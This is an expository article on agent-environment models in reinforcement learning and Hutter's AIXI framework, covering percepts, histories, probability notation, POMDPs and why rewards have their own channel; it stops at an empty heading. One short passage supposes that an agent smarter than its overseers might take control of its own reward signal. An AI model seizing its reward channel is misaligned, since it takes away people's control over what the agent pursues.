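# Agent-environment models with separate observation and reward channels

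## What is an agent-environment model?

An agent-environment model is a mathematical description of an agent and the world it acts on, treated as two systems that take turns sending each other symbols. On each turn, the agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number that scores how things are going for the agent. Reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a system can learn from scores by trial and error, generally uses models of this kind. Around 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter gave the model an unusually general form to define AIXI, an ideal agent that starts out knowing almost nothing about its world.

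### The parts of the model

The *agent* is whatever chooses the actions, and the *environment* is everything else. Almost anything can be an agent. The textbook chapter *Agents and Environments* lists a person, a dog, a worm, a lamp and a corporation. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), assigns to the environment whatever the agent cannot change at will. Under this rule, the boundary rarely matches the surface of a body or machine. A robot's motors and sensors are part of the environment, as are a person's muscles and whatever calculates the reward. The boundary doesn't depend on what the agent knows, since someone can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still fail to solve it. The modeller also has some choice about where to draw the boundary. A driver's actions might be muscle twitches,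 turns of the steering wheel, or decisions about which town to visit, and each choice puts the boundary in a different place.

An *action* is one symbol from a fixed, finite set, such as left, right, up and down. The environment's reply is a *percept*, and it has two parts. The *observation* carries information but has no built-in value. The *reward* is a number that the agent is, by definition, out to collect. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, a paper that proposes a formal measure of machine intelligence, illustrate this with a set of three possible percepts:

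(cold, 0.0), (warm, 1.0), (hot, 0.3)

The agent observes a temperature and receives the number beside it as its reward. The middle temperature has the highest reward, so a rule like "hotter is better" would mislead the agent. Only the reward, not the word "warm" itself, marks warm as the good outcome. Each temperature in this small set comes with a single reward, but the definition would also allow a larger set containing both (warm, 1.0) and (warm, 0.0).

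Observations can be very complex, while the reward is still a single number. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives a limb movement as an example of an action and a camera image as an example of an observation. In its chess example, the reward is +1 for winning, −1 for losing, and 0 at all other times, so almost every percept in the game has a reward of zero. The range of rewards is a convention. Legg and Hutter keep rewards between 0 and 1, and other authors allow negative ones.

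One action and the percept that follows it make a *cycle*. Cycles count decisions, and they need not take equal amounts of real time. The *history* is the record of everything exchanged so far. With a for action, o for observation and r for reward, the first three cycles look like this:

a₁ o₁ r₁ a₂ o₂ r₂ a₃ o₃ r₃

Legg and Hutter's Two Coins Game illustrates what these letters stand for. In each cycle, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. The guess is the action and the number of heads is the observation. The player wins both coins if the guess is right, so the reward is 1 dollar for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. A game might begin as follows.

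| Cycle | Action (guess) | Observation (heads) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The player chooses actions using a *policy*, a rule that gives the next action for every possible history. If the coins are fair, exactly one head turns up half the time, while no heads and two heads each turn up a quarter of the time, so the best policy is to guess 1 regardless of the history. If the coins may be biased, a better policy counts the heads and switches to 0 if they are rare enough or 2 if they are common enough. A policy may also be random, giving a probability to each action. Legg and Hutter place no limit on what generates the actions. Their examples include a program that prints the digits of √e, a function that no computer could calculate, and a human pushing buttons on a keyboard. The environment receives only actions from any of these, and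 the policy fully describes the agent mathematically.

### Who moves first

Formulations differ on whether the agent or the environment goes first, and Hutter has used both conventions. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) has the agent go first. The action in cycle k depends on everything from cycles 1 to k−1, and the percept then depends on that history and the new action. Legg and Hutter have the environment go first, so their histories run o₁ r₁ a₁ o₂ r₂ a₂ and so on.

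They call this "not a serious restriction", since each kind of model can be converted into the other. An agent-first model becomes environment-first if the environment opens with a blank percept that is always the same and carries a reward of 0. To convert the other way, the agent opens with a dummy action that has no effect. These conversions change the numbering but nothing of substance. The reward that follows the first action is r₁ in Hutter's version and r₂ in Legg and Hutter's. The numbering affects Legg and Hutter's own Two Coins Game, where the formula scores each toss against the guess numbered one earlier, so the first percept has no guess to be scored against. Sutton and Barto number from zero, starting with a state of the world, and remark that the literature contains more than one convention for the reward's index.

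From here on the agent moves first. A history opens with a₁, and rₖ is the reward that follows aₖ.

### Two machines and two shared tapes

Hutter describes this exchange concretely, which makes some hidden assumptions visible. He starts with the case where nothing is random and a computer program could play either role. The agent and the environment are then both Turing machines. A Turing machine is the standard abstract model of a computer, a device that follows a finite set of rules to read and write symbols on long tapes.

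The agent and the environment are each a machine with an input tape, an output tape, and a work tape for its own calculations. The machine can only move forward on its input and output tapes, but it can move in both directions on its work tape. The agent writes its actions on the tape that the environment reads as input, and the environment writes percepts on the tape that the agent reads as input. There are therefore four tapes in all, two shared and two private.

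The work tapes start blank. In each cycle the agent writes an action, the environment reads it and writes a reward and an observation, and the agent reads those. Hutter also requires the reading head on a shared tape to stay to the left of the writing head, so a machine can't read a symbol before the other machine has written it. This gives the model a direction of time, since a percept can depend on past and present actions but never on later ones. Hutter calls machines and environments that respect this *chronological*.

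If the agent and environment are both deterministic, one agent program and one environment program produce exactly one history. A deterministic agent also needs no separate memory of its past actions, since it can recompute them from the percepts, as Hutter notes. An agent that chooses actions randomly can't recompute them from the percepts alone, which is one reason to keep actions in the history.

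Hutter says that the private tapes hold each machine's "secrets", and neither machine can access the other's. The environment can influence the agent only by writing percepts. It can't read or alter the agent's calculations.

So far, the agent and the environment are the same kind of machine, and swapping their names would change nothing. Hutter distinguishes them by splitting the environment's output into an observation and a reward and giving the agent the task of maximising the reward. The environment has no such task. It may learn from the agent, but the definition doesn't require it to.

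### States, hidden states and no states

Most work in reinforcement learning uses a more restricted model, the *Markov decision process* (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, and the agent sees which state it is in. The probabilities of the next state and the next reward depend only on the current state and the chosen action.

Sutton and Barto's example in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* is an office robot that collects empty soda cans. Its world has only two states, high battery and low battery. In either state the robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also recharge. Searching on a high battery leaves the battery high with a fixed probability α and low otherwise. Each can gives a reward of +1, but searching on a low battery risks draining it, in which case someone has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3. These probabilities don't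 depend on how the battery became low. Sutton and Barto treat this independence from the past as a requirement on the state more than on the world, so the state has to include whatever about the past still matters for the future.

In a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, the state still determines the probabilities of what happens after each action, but the agent doesn't see the state. It receives observations whose probabilities depend on the hidden state. The can-collecting robot faces a POMDP if its battery gauge is faulty. It can no longer determine its state from a single reading, so it has to combine past readings with its past actions. If it knows the relevant probabilities, it can keep a probability for each hidden state and update these after every observation. Karl Johan Åström described decision problems of this type in 1965.

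In Hutter's model, the next percept may depend on the entire history in any way, and the model does not specify a set of states, hidden or otherwise. MDPs and POMDPs with finitely many observations, actions and rewards are special cases. For example, an MDP is an environment where the observation is the state and the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action.

This model is formally an MDP if we treat the whole history as the state, as Hutter does, because the history contains everything about the past that matters. But histories always get longer, so the agent never occupies the same state twice. The soda-can robot can try searching with a low battery a thousand times and average the results, whereas an agent whose state is its history gets only one attempt per state. It can learn only by guessing how different histories resemble one another.

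Observations may repeat even if histories don't, but *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* advises against counting on it. Hutter has in mind an agent at least as complex as a human being, with something like a video camera for input. He estimates that an action and percept together take up about 2¹⁶ bits (some 65,000), which allows 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ combinations, and that a lifetime has roughly 2³² cycles (a little over four billion). That is far too few cycles to try every action, see every percept, or rely on exact repeats. Hutter allows for simple examples that don't fit these proportions, such as the Two Coins Game. The only finiteness assumptions he needs for his main results are finite sets of actions and percepts, bounded rewards, and a finite planning horizon for the agent.

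The model is general enough to allow environments in which a sensible agent can do worse than a less capable one. Legg and Hutter describe a stranger who lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table and asks of each in turn, "Yes or No?" Anyone who answers "Yes" gets the note. After twelve rounds a sensible player has worked out the pattern, and in the thirteenth the stranger shoots whoever answers "Yes". Nothing in the first twelve rounds reveals the danger, and a player who had failed to spot the pattern might well survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence can't mean success in every environment, and that one has to ask how well an agent does across many of them.

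### Where the model comes from

Control engineers had the same arrangement under other names. Their controller sends control signals to a plant, the system under control, such as a chemical reactor or an aircraft. Much of control theory can do without a reward signal, because the objective is to keep the plant on a reference trajectory specified in advance. In *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, Sutton, Barto and Williams distinguish such problems from optimal control, where the aim is to maximize or minimize some measure of the plant's behaviour and there may be no reference trajectory. They classify reinforcement learning as optimal control.

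The other ancestor is Ray Solomonoff's 1964 universal method for predicting the next symbol of a sequence. It combines the computable explanations of the symbols so far, giving simpler ones more weight, and its predictions converge to the true probabilities if those are computable. However, its predictions have no effect on what comes next.

*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000) joined the two lines of work by letting the sequence depend on the agent's actions. Hutter already models the agent and environment as two machines, though he calls the reward "credit" and the observation the "regular part" of the input. He attributes the framework to sequential decision theory, and traces the method for calculating the best action to a special case in von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book on game theory. His contribution was to replace the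 known environment that decision theory assumes with a generalised version of Solomonoff's predictor.

The 2003 report replaced "credit" with "reward", and Hutter's *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) developed the theory at book length. The book's web page offers cash prizes for solutions to some of the open problems, including 100 to 500 euros for better guarantees of AIXI's performance. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Hutter, Quarel and Catt, is a gentler textbook. They call it both a prequel and a sequel to the 2005 book because it teaches the prerequisites more slowly and covers the twenty years of results in between.

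## How is a world that answers by chance written down?

Hutter's two machines cannot represent chance events such as a coin toss or a faulty sensor reading. To add chance, he first describes a deterministic world as a function, then puts a probability distribution over many such functions. Most later authors define the probability of the next percept directly, without mentioning the functions. The two descriptions are equivalent for an agent that seeks reward, but Hutter's shows what the probabilities might mean.

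### Worlds as functions

Write e for a percept, so that e₁ stands for o₁ and r₁ together. A deterministic environment is a function q that turns a sequence of actions into an equally long sequence of percepts:

q(a₁ a₂ … aₖ) = e₁ e₂ … eₖ

In its simplest form, the chronological condition is that adding an action to the input adds a percept to the output and leaves the earlier percepts unchanged.

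In the Two Coins Game, the player guesses the number of heads. Suppose someone tossed the coins for three rounds last night and sealed the results in an envelope: 1 head, 2 heads, 1 head. These results fix the function q. The guesses 1, 1, 2 earn rewards of $1, $0 and $0, while the guesses 1, 2, 1 earn $1 each round. q has a response for all 27 sequences of three guesses, though the player will use only one of them.

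A guess in this game affects the reward but not the coins. In other worlds much more depends on the actions, and the number of possible functions grows quickly. For example, a box might have a left button, a right button and a lamp, with rewards left out. For a single press there are four possible worlds, since the lamp might come on for both buttons, for neither, only for left, or only for right. For two presses there are 64, because the function specifies the lamp's response to each of the two possible first presses and each of the four possible pairs of presses, which makes six yes-or-no choices. For three presses there are 16,384.

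### From functions to probabilities

Next, Hutter replaces the single function q with a probability distribution μ(q) over functions. In his account, these probabilities can describe random behavior in the environment or, if the environment is deterministic, our incomplete information about which function is the true one. He adds that randomness and incomplete information can occur together.

With fair coins there are 27 possible envelopes for three rounds, and the one above has probability 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/16. If nobody has tossed the coins yet, this is the chance that they will come out this way, but if the envelope is already on the table, it measures how much the player knows about its contents. Each guess is equally likely to be right in both cases, so playing the game can't settle which reading is correct.

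To get from functions to percepts, fix a sequence of actions and ask how likely a particular sequence of percepts is. Some functions respond to those actions with exactly those percepts, and Hutter's identity adds up their probabilities:

μ(e₁ … eₖ ‖ a₁ … aₖ) = Σ μ(q), over every q with q(a₁ … aₖ) = e₁ … eₖ

The double bar separates the percepts, which have probabilities here, from the actions, which someone has to supply. Hutter instead underlined the percepts and left the actions plain.

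Each percept rules out the functions that would have produced something else. The probability of the next percept is the total weight of the functions that would remain after it, divided by the total weight of those that remain now. In the coin game, a first toss with one head leaves 9 of the 27 envelopes, with a combined probability of 1/2. Among these, the envelopes with two heads in the second round have a combined probability of 1/8. The chance of two heads next is therefore 1/8 ÷ 1/2 = 1/4, the same as before the first toss.

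If the player instead knows that the coins are either both double-headed or both double-tailed, and considers the two cases equally likely, only two envelopes are possible: "2, 2, 2" and "0, 0, 0", each with probability 1/2. The probability of two heads is 1/2 in the first round and either 1 or 0 in every later round, depending on the first result. So a distribution over functions can represent both fresh chance in each round and a single unknown fact that was true from the start.

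Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, use "noise" for fresh chance and "uncertainty" for the unknown fact. For an agent whose belief is a weighted average of candidate environments, noise is the randomness within a candidate and uncertainty is the spread of weight across candidates. The identity shows that this division depends partly on the choice of candidates. If every candidate is a deterministic function, even a fair coin flip counts as uncertainty.

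The step from functions to percept probabilities loses some information. In the lamp example with a single press, suppose μ gives probability 1/2 to "on for both buttons" and 1/2 to "on for neither", or instead gives 1/2 to "on only for left" and 1/2 to "on only for right". Either way, the lamp comes on with probability 1/2 whichever button the agent presses. But if the agent presses left and the lamp comes on, the first distribution implies that right would have worked too, and the second implies that it wouldn't have. The agent can never check, because it can't press both buttons in the same cycle. Hutter states a theorem that, despite this loss, an agent that maximises expected reward takes the same actions whether it plans with the functions or with the percept probabilities that the identity produces from them.

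Conversely, one can start with the percept probabilities and use them to draw a response in advance for every possible combination of history and action, each independently of the rest. Together, these responses form a randomly chosen function q. Choosing q this way reproduces the original probabilities because histories never repeat, so the interaction uses each response at most once.

### The next percept

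*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) starts from the result of this derivation, defining an environment as a function that takes a history and an action and returns a probability for each possible percept. If h is the history before cycle k, the probability of the next percept is μ(eₖ | h aₖ). A deterministic environment is the special case where, for every history and action, one percept has probability 1. A single unexpected percept rules out a deterministic environment, but an unlikely percept is only evidence against a random one.

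The chain rule multiplies these probabilities to give the probability of a whole sequence. For three cycles it reads

μ(e₁ e₂ e₃ ‖ a₁ a₂ a₃) = μ(e₁ | a₁) × μ(e₂ | a₁ e₁ a₂) × μ(e₃ | a₁ e₁ a₂ e₂ a₃)

Dividing the probability of all three percepts by the probability of the first two recovers the last factor. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) adds the condition that the history so far has positive probability, since otherwise the division is 0/0. The two forms therefore differ slightly, in that next-percept probabilities can specify what would follow an impossible history but sequence probabilities can't.

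*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) treats the sequence form as basic. Its definition has a separate function for each length n, which takes n actions and returns a probability distribution over sequences of n percepts. These functions have to fit together, and the chronological condition describes how. For two cycles,

Σ μ(e₁ e₂ ‖ a₁ a₂) over every possible e₂ = μ(e₁ ‖ a₁)

The second action appears on the left but not on the right, so the probability of the first percept doesn't depend on what the agent does in the second cycle. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) states the condition for infinite action sequences. If two of them agree up to cycle t, every sequence of t percepts must have the same probability under both.

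If a lamp came on at the first press exactly when the agent was going to press left at the second, it would violate the condition, because the probability of its coming on would be 1 or 0 depending on a later action. A lamp controlled by a device that forecasts the second press from the first is acceptable, however accurate the forecasts, because the device uses only what has already happened.

According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), meeting the chronological condition is equivalent to being a product of next-percept probabilities, but this equivalence doesn't seem to hold under a restriction common in AIXI theory. The restriction admits only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with estimates that keep rising towards the true value but give no indication of how far away it is. It also allows the probabilities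 to sum to less than 1, which makes them a semimeasure. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that if a program can approximate the next-percept probabilities in this way, it can approximate the sequence probabilities too, but the reverse doesn't follow. Multiplying rising estimates gives another rising estimate. Recovering the next-percept probabilities requires dividing one rising estimate by another, and the result may fall as the denominator rises.

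### Observation and reward in one draw

The environment assigns a single probability to the observation and reward together. One can always split this joint probability in two:

μ(o r | h a) = μ(o | h a) × μ(r | h a o)

The first factor gives the probability of the observation, and the second gives the probability of the reward given that observation. The opposite order is equally valid, but drawing the two independently would usually describe a different world.

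In the Two Coins Game, the first factor is the chance of each number of heads, which doesn't depend on the guess. The second factor involves no chance, since the reward is always 1 if the guess matches the number of heads and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying the factors gives the complete environment for fair coins.

| Guess | 0 heads | 1 head | 2 heads | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4, reward 1 | 1/2, reward 0 | 1/4, reward 0 | 1/4 |
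| 1 | 1/4, reward 0 | 1/2, reward 1 | 1/4, reward 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4, reward 0 | 1/2, reward 0 | 1/4, reward 1 | 1/4 |

Each row sums to 1, and every pair the table omits, such as a right guess with no reward, has probability 0. A player who guesses 1 has a 1/2 chance of seeing one head and a 1/2 chance of winning. If these were independent, a quarter of the time the player would see one head and win nothing, which the rules don't allow.

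Legg and Hutter's printed formula for this game mistakenly gives each wrong outcome the total probability of a wrong guess. After a guess of 0, for instance, one head and two heads each have probability 3/4, when they should have 1/2 and 1/4. The probabilities therefore sum to 7/4 after a guess of 0 or 2, and to 3/2 after a guess of 1. The expected rewards are still correct because wrong guesses earn nothing, so the player should still always guess 1.

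Biased coins change only the first factor. If each coin lands heads with probability p, the chances of no heads, one head and two heads are (1−p)², 2p(1−p) and p². Guessing 2 is better than guessing 1 when p² exceeds 2p(1−p), or when p is above 2/3. By symmetry, guessing 0 is best when p is below 1/3. In the game with fake coins, guessing 1 never wins. The player's best strategy is to guess 0 or 2 in the first round, with an even chance of being right, and then repeat the number of heads that came up.

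In the Two Coins Game only the observation is random, but in other environments the randomness can be in the reward instead. In a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which an agent chooses between slot machines with different payouts, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* allows only one possible observation, so the first factor is always 1. Rewards are also random in the gridworlds that Aslanides and colleagues use in their experiments, where an agent moves between the tiles of a square grid and each observation shows which of the four neighbouring tiles are walls. Some tiles give a reward of 100 with a fixed probability, but the observations don't distinguish these tiles from empty ones. An agent that knows the layout and its own position can predict the observation with certainty and still not know whether it will receive a reward.

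### Why the actions are inputs

The environment takes actions as inputs and assigns them no probabilities, which the double bar makes clear. In ordinary probability, the single bar in μ(e | h a) would mean "given that this action happened", which treats the action as a random event with its own probability. *AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis that accompanies a browser demonstration of AIXI and related agents, calls the single bar an "abuse of notation".

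The probability of a toss can depend on whether the player chose the guesses or someone else supplied them. Suppose a copycat player guesses 1 in the first round and afterwards always guesses the number of heads that last came up. A spectator who can't see the coins but hears the player guess 1 and then 2 can be certain that the first toss showed two heads, so that event has probability 1 given the guesses. If someone else supplies the guesses 1 and 2, the probability in the environment that the first toss shows two heads is still 1/4, because the second guess has no influence on the first toss. The spectator's probability depends on how this particular player behaves, while the environment's is the same for every player.

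A joint distribution over actions and percepts would also have gaps. If a player always guesses 1, then a guess of 2 has probability 0, and the conditional probability of any percept after it is again 0/0. The table above has a row for that guess even if nobody ever makes it. An agent needs such rows to work out whether a different policy would do better.

The terminology has caused some confusion. Hutter called an environment a chronological conditional semimeasure. *On the Computability of AIXI* keeps the word "conditional" but warns that these objects don't specify conditional probabilities, and a year later *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* replaced it with "contextual". The older word is still in use, for example in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025).

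A policy has the same form as an environment with the roles reversed. It gives a probability π(a | h) for each next action and takes the percepts as inputs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defines the two side by side, as "policy-like" and "environment-like" versions of one kind of object. Neither of them alone gives the probability of a history, because each is missing half of the symbols. Together they do:

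probability of a₁ e₁ … aₖ eₖ = π(a₁) × μ(e₁ | a₁) × … × π(aₖ | h) × μ(eₖ | h aₖ)

where h is again the history before cycle k. Take a game in which the guesses are 1, 1, 2 and the tosses show 1, 2 and 1 heads. The environment's three factors are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, which multiply to 1/16. If the player picks every guess at random, the policy contributes 1/3 each time, or 1/27 in all, and the history has probability 1/432. If the player always guesses 1, the third guess was impossible and the history has probability 0. The copycat would have made exactly these guesses after these tosses, so for the copycat the probability is 1/16. The environment's contribution is the same in all three cases. (Models that treat the agent as part of the world do put probabilities on its actions as well.)

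### Removing a hidden state

In a POMDP, the hidden state changes from s to s′ after action a with some probability T(s′ | s, a), and the agent then receives percept e with some probability P(e | s′). To turn this into an environment of the kind above, one has to remove the states from the description. The calculation goes through every path that the states might have taken, finds the probability of that path together with the percepts, and adds up the results:

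μ(e₁ … eₖ ‖ a₁ … aₖ) = Σ T(s₁ | s₀, a₁) P(e₁ | s₁) × … × T(sₖ | sₖ₋₁, aₖ) P(eₖ | sₖ), over all paths s₁ … sₖ

The definition in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* has the product but omits the sum, an omission that would be right only if a single path were possible.

In a small example, the soda-can robot with the faulty gauge starts with its battery high. A search leaves the battery high with probability 0.6 and low with probability 0.4, and waiting doesn't change the charge. The gauge gives the correct reading 80% of the time. No cans turn up, so every reward is 0 and a percept is just a gauge reading.

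The robot searches once. The gauge can read "high" either because the battery is high and the gauge is right or because the battery is low and the gauge is wrong. The probability of a "high" reading is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56.

Then it waits. The battery can't change during this cycle, so only two paths are possible. The probability that the battery stays high and both readings are "high" is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.384. The probability that it stays low and both readings are "high" is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.016, so the total probability of two "high" readings is 0.40. Dividing this by 0.56, the probability that the first reading is "high", gives a probability of about 0.71 that the next reading is also "high" after one "high" reading.

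The same calculation works for other readings. In each row below, the robot has searched once and has waited ever since.

| Readings so far | Chance that the battery is high | Chance that the next reading is "high" if the robot waits |
|---|---|---|
| high | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| low | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| high, high | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| low, high | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The last two rows have the same latest reading and the same next action but different odds, so the gauge readings don't form an MDP, even though the battery does. In the last row, the two contradictory readings cancel out, and the robot is back at 0.6, where it was before it looked at the gauge. If the reward also depended on the battery, it would enter P alongside the reading, and the robot could use it as evidence in the same way.

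In a two-state world, the number of paths doubles with every cycle and passes a billion at the thirtieth. Keeping the middle column up to date is enough, so there is no need to list the paths.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* lists three sources of randomness in an environment: noise in the world, noise in the sensors and errors in the model. The battery is an example of the first and the gauge of the second. Model error may well be present too, since a fixed chance of 0.6 probably stands in for details like the slope of the floor and the age of the battery. To that extent, the 0.6 reflects ignorance about a world that might be deterministic, as in Hutter's second reading.

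The conversion also works in reverse if there are enough states, because any environment becomes a POMDP when the hidden state is the entire history. Aslanides and colleagues accordingly describe the environment as a POMDP "without loss of generality". Full generality needs infinitely many states. For example, a short program can give a reward of 1 in cycles 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on through the square numbers, and 0 in all others. No POMDP with finitely many states can do this forever, because a finite system whose output is certain eventually repeats itself, and the gaps between square numbers keep growing. Aslanides and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the state be a point in a continuous space, where a single coordinate has enough decimal places to record a whole history. *AIXIjs* makes the same claim of generality but then assumes a finite set of states, which is enough for its small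 simulated worlds but not for every environment in the theory.

### Computable odds and uncomputable outcomes

The definition so far allows environments that no one could specify, such as one where a coin's chance of landing heads is a number whose digits no program can produce. Legg and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring the environment's probabilities to be computable, which means that some program can take any history and action and calculate the probability of each possible percept as precisely as anyone wants. They require this partly so that people can use a computer to test agents in these environments. They also see no evidence that the physical universe violates this requirement. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* agrees, on the grounds that current quantum mechanics and general relativity are both computable and that a physical system with finite volume and energy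 can hold only a finite amount of information.

The requirement applies to the probabilities, not the outcomes. Legg and Hutter point out that the probabilities of a fair coin are computable, but a typical endless sequence of its tosses isn't. The probabilities are easy to compute because every sequence of n tosses has probability 1/2ⁿ. If a program prints an endless sequence of heads and tails, the chance that the coin matches it for n tosses is also 1/2ⁿ. This shrinks towards 0 as n grows, so the chance that the coin matches it forever is 0. Every program is a finite text, so all programs can be put in a single list, and the combined probability of a list of events that each have probability 0 is also 0. The coin therefore produces, with probability 1, a sequence that no program prints.

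If a deterministic world must be a program, a fair coin can be treated as ignorance about that world for any fixed number of tosses, but not for an endless game. A fixed number of tosses has finitely many possible sequences, and a program can print each one. Almost every endless sequence is one that no program could print. Someone who believes the world is a deterministic program, and is unsure only which one, must give at least one program a positive probability, so their beliefs cannot match a fair coin, which gives every endless sequence a probability of 0.

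## Why does the score come through its own channel?

The environment draws the observation and the reward together, so the probabilities would work just as well if each percept were a single symbol. Splitting the percept adds only a rule about which part the agent is trying to increase. Hutter's work contains two arguments for this rule, one about testing agents and one about controlling them.

### Setting a task without words

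Legg and Hutter informally define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They get from this definition to the reward channel in four steps.

1. Intelligence shows only in the pursuit of a goal. An agent without one might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but nobody could observe its intelligence and it would have no practical consequences.
2. Building a goal into the agent limits it to that goal, whereas a test of general ability has to set the same agent many different tasks.
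3. Explaining each task in language assumes too much. It works for people, but even with a dog or a cat, explanation doesn't achieve much.
4. The agent therefore needs a signal that it can use without understanding language. Legg and Hutter choose the one with the "simplest possible semantics", a number that indicates how good the agent's current situation is.

The result is a compromise, because the agent still has a built-in goal of getting more reward. Legg and Hutter call this its goal in the narrow sense. Its goal in the broad sense is whatever the environment rewards. A dog's narrow goal might be to get treats, while its broad goal is to roll over or open a puzzle box, depending on what its trainer rewards. A tester can set a new task by changing only the environment. For example, if the Two Coins Game rewarded wrong guesses instead of right ones, the same player would have a new broad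 goal.

The argument supports the need for an adjustable goal better than it supports the need for a separate number. An agent that understands language could receive its instructions as observations, but it would still need a built-in goal, such as "do what the text says", to make it follow them. Legg and Hutter's version requires less of the agent, which only has to prefer larger numbers to smaller ones.

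This simplicity has a drawback, which Legg and Hutter know from research on animals. A rat that fails to earn its food may be unable to solve the problem, or it may not have worked out what the problem is. Rewards don't separate these two failures. Someone who knows the rules of the Two Coins Game can guess 1 from the first round, but an agent guided only by rewards must first discover that its actions are guesses.

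### Who decides what is good

Hutter gave the other argument in his 2003 report. The agent and the environment start out as interchangeable machines, but he has only the environment give rewards because people will eventually be the environment that the agent communicates with. They will want to dictate what is good and what is wrong, "not the other way round". In the simplest case, the reward is 1 for "correct" and 0 for "error".

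The people could still treat part of the agent's output as a reward for themselves. Hutter adds that the agent may become more intelligent than its environment. His argument assumes that people keep control of the reward, but they may not if the agent can affect the signal.

Hutter's argument also gives a better reason to keep the reward apart from the observation, since the people who judge the agent may know things that it can't observe. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) distinguish *subjective goals*, where the agent observes the reward or can calculate it from its observations, from *objective goals*, where an outside designer supplies the reward using their own observations. If a robot cleans a carpet and its owner judges the result by smell, the robot's camera may show no difference between a good job and a bad one. A designer who sees no more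 than the agent does might instead give the agent a utility function to apply to its own history.

### Changing the labels

The two parts of a percept, the observation and the reward, differ in how renaming affects them. Giving each observation a new, distinct name doesn't change the best achievable value, but renaming the rewards in the same way can change which policy is best.

To prove the claim about observations, take a lifetime of m cycles, and let the value of a policy be its expected total reward. Call the original environment μ and the renamed one μ′. For any history h, let h′ be the same history with the new names. Renaming changes no probabilities, so

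μ′(o′ r | h′ a) = μ(o r | h a)

Now take any policy π for the original environment. Its translation π′ converts the new names back into the old ones and then acts as π would:

π′(a | h′) = π(a | h)

The probability of a whole history is the product of these factors, so h′ is as likely under π′ and μ′ as h is under π and μ. The two histories contain the same rewards and so have the same total, which means π′ has the same value in μ′ as π has in μ. No two observations share a name, so the translation can be reversed, and every policy for μ′ is the translation of some policy for μ. The set of possible values is therefore the same in both environments, and so is the maximum.

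In the Two Coins Game, the environment could show a triangle, a circle or a square instead of the number of heads. With fair coins, the best policy would still be to guess 1 every time, and it would earn the same 50 cents a round on average. If two observations shared a name, the agent might lose information it needs, and the best achievable value could fall. The proof doesn't cover the speed of learning. If the names change from cycle to cycle according to a complicated code, the best achievable value stays the same, but an agent that has to work out the code may take a long time to reach it.

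If the observations stay the same but the two rewards are swapped, a right guess earns 0 and a wrong guess earns 1. This loses no information, since the player can still tell which guesses were right. But guessing 0 or 2 now earns 3/4 on average, while guessing 1 still earns 1/2, so guessing 1 goes from the best choice in every round to the worst.

Changing the rewards can change which action is best, even if their order stays the same. Suppose an agent can receive Legg and Hutter's percepts (cold, 0.0), (warm, 1.0) and (hot, 0.3). One button always produces "hot", while another produces "warm" with probability 0.4 and "cold" otherwise. The second button is better, with an expected reward of 0.4 against 0.3. If the reward for "hot" rises to 0.5, the order is unchanged, but the first button becomes better. The agent's choices depend on the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards. Over a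 lifetime of fixed length, the only changes that preserve the best choices in every environment are multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number and adding the same amount to each.

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to the words of a language. They hold that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. The meaning of a set of rewards is the ranking of policies it produces, so two different sets can have the same meaning. For example, a runner wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, sets the extra goal of beating the previous day's time. If getting faster earns a reward and getting slower carries no penalty, the best plan is to slow down and speed up again forever. If each minute slower loses as much reward as each minute faster earns, the extra rewards cancel out whenever the runner slows down and returns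 to the earlier time, and the original goal still determines the best plan. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that extra rewards may alter the best behaviour unless they have this form, the change in some quantity from one moment to the next.

### Worlds where one channel is idle

Two of Legg and Hutter's environments show that observations and rewards can vary independently. In one, the observation is always blank. The agent chooses "up" or "down" in each cycle. In cycle k, it receives a reward of 2⁻ᵏ if its action differs from the previous one, and 0 if it repeats the action. These shrinking rewards keep the total below 1. The best policy is to alternate between the two actions.

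This agent never observes anything, yet it has something to learn and can learn it only from the reward. The reward can't be a function of the latest observation, which is the same blank for both outcomes, or of the latest action. Legg and Hutter describe a very simple learning agent that keeps statistics on which reward follows each pair of observation and action. That agent can't discover the pattern, but a version that keeps statistics on the last two cycles can.

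The other environment, by contrast, is a very complex world with a rich set of relationships between actions and observations, but its reward is always the maximum. The agent will probably never learn to predict what it observes next, yet every policy is optimal, including doing nothing. Legg and Hutter use this case to separate the complexity of a world from the difficulty of a task. A task is difficult if even its simplest good solution is complex. The observations could show that this world is complex, but the task is easy only because of the reward.

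### The reward hypothesis

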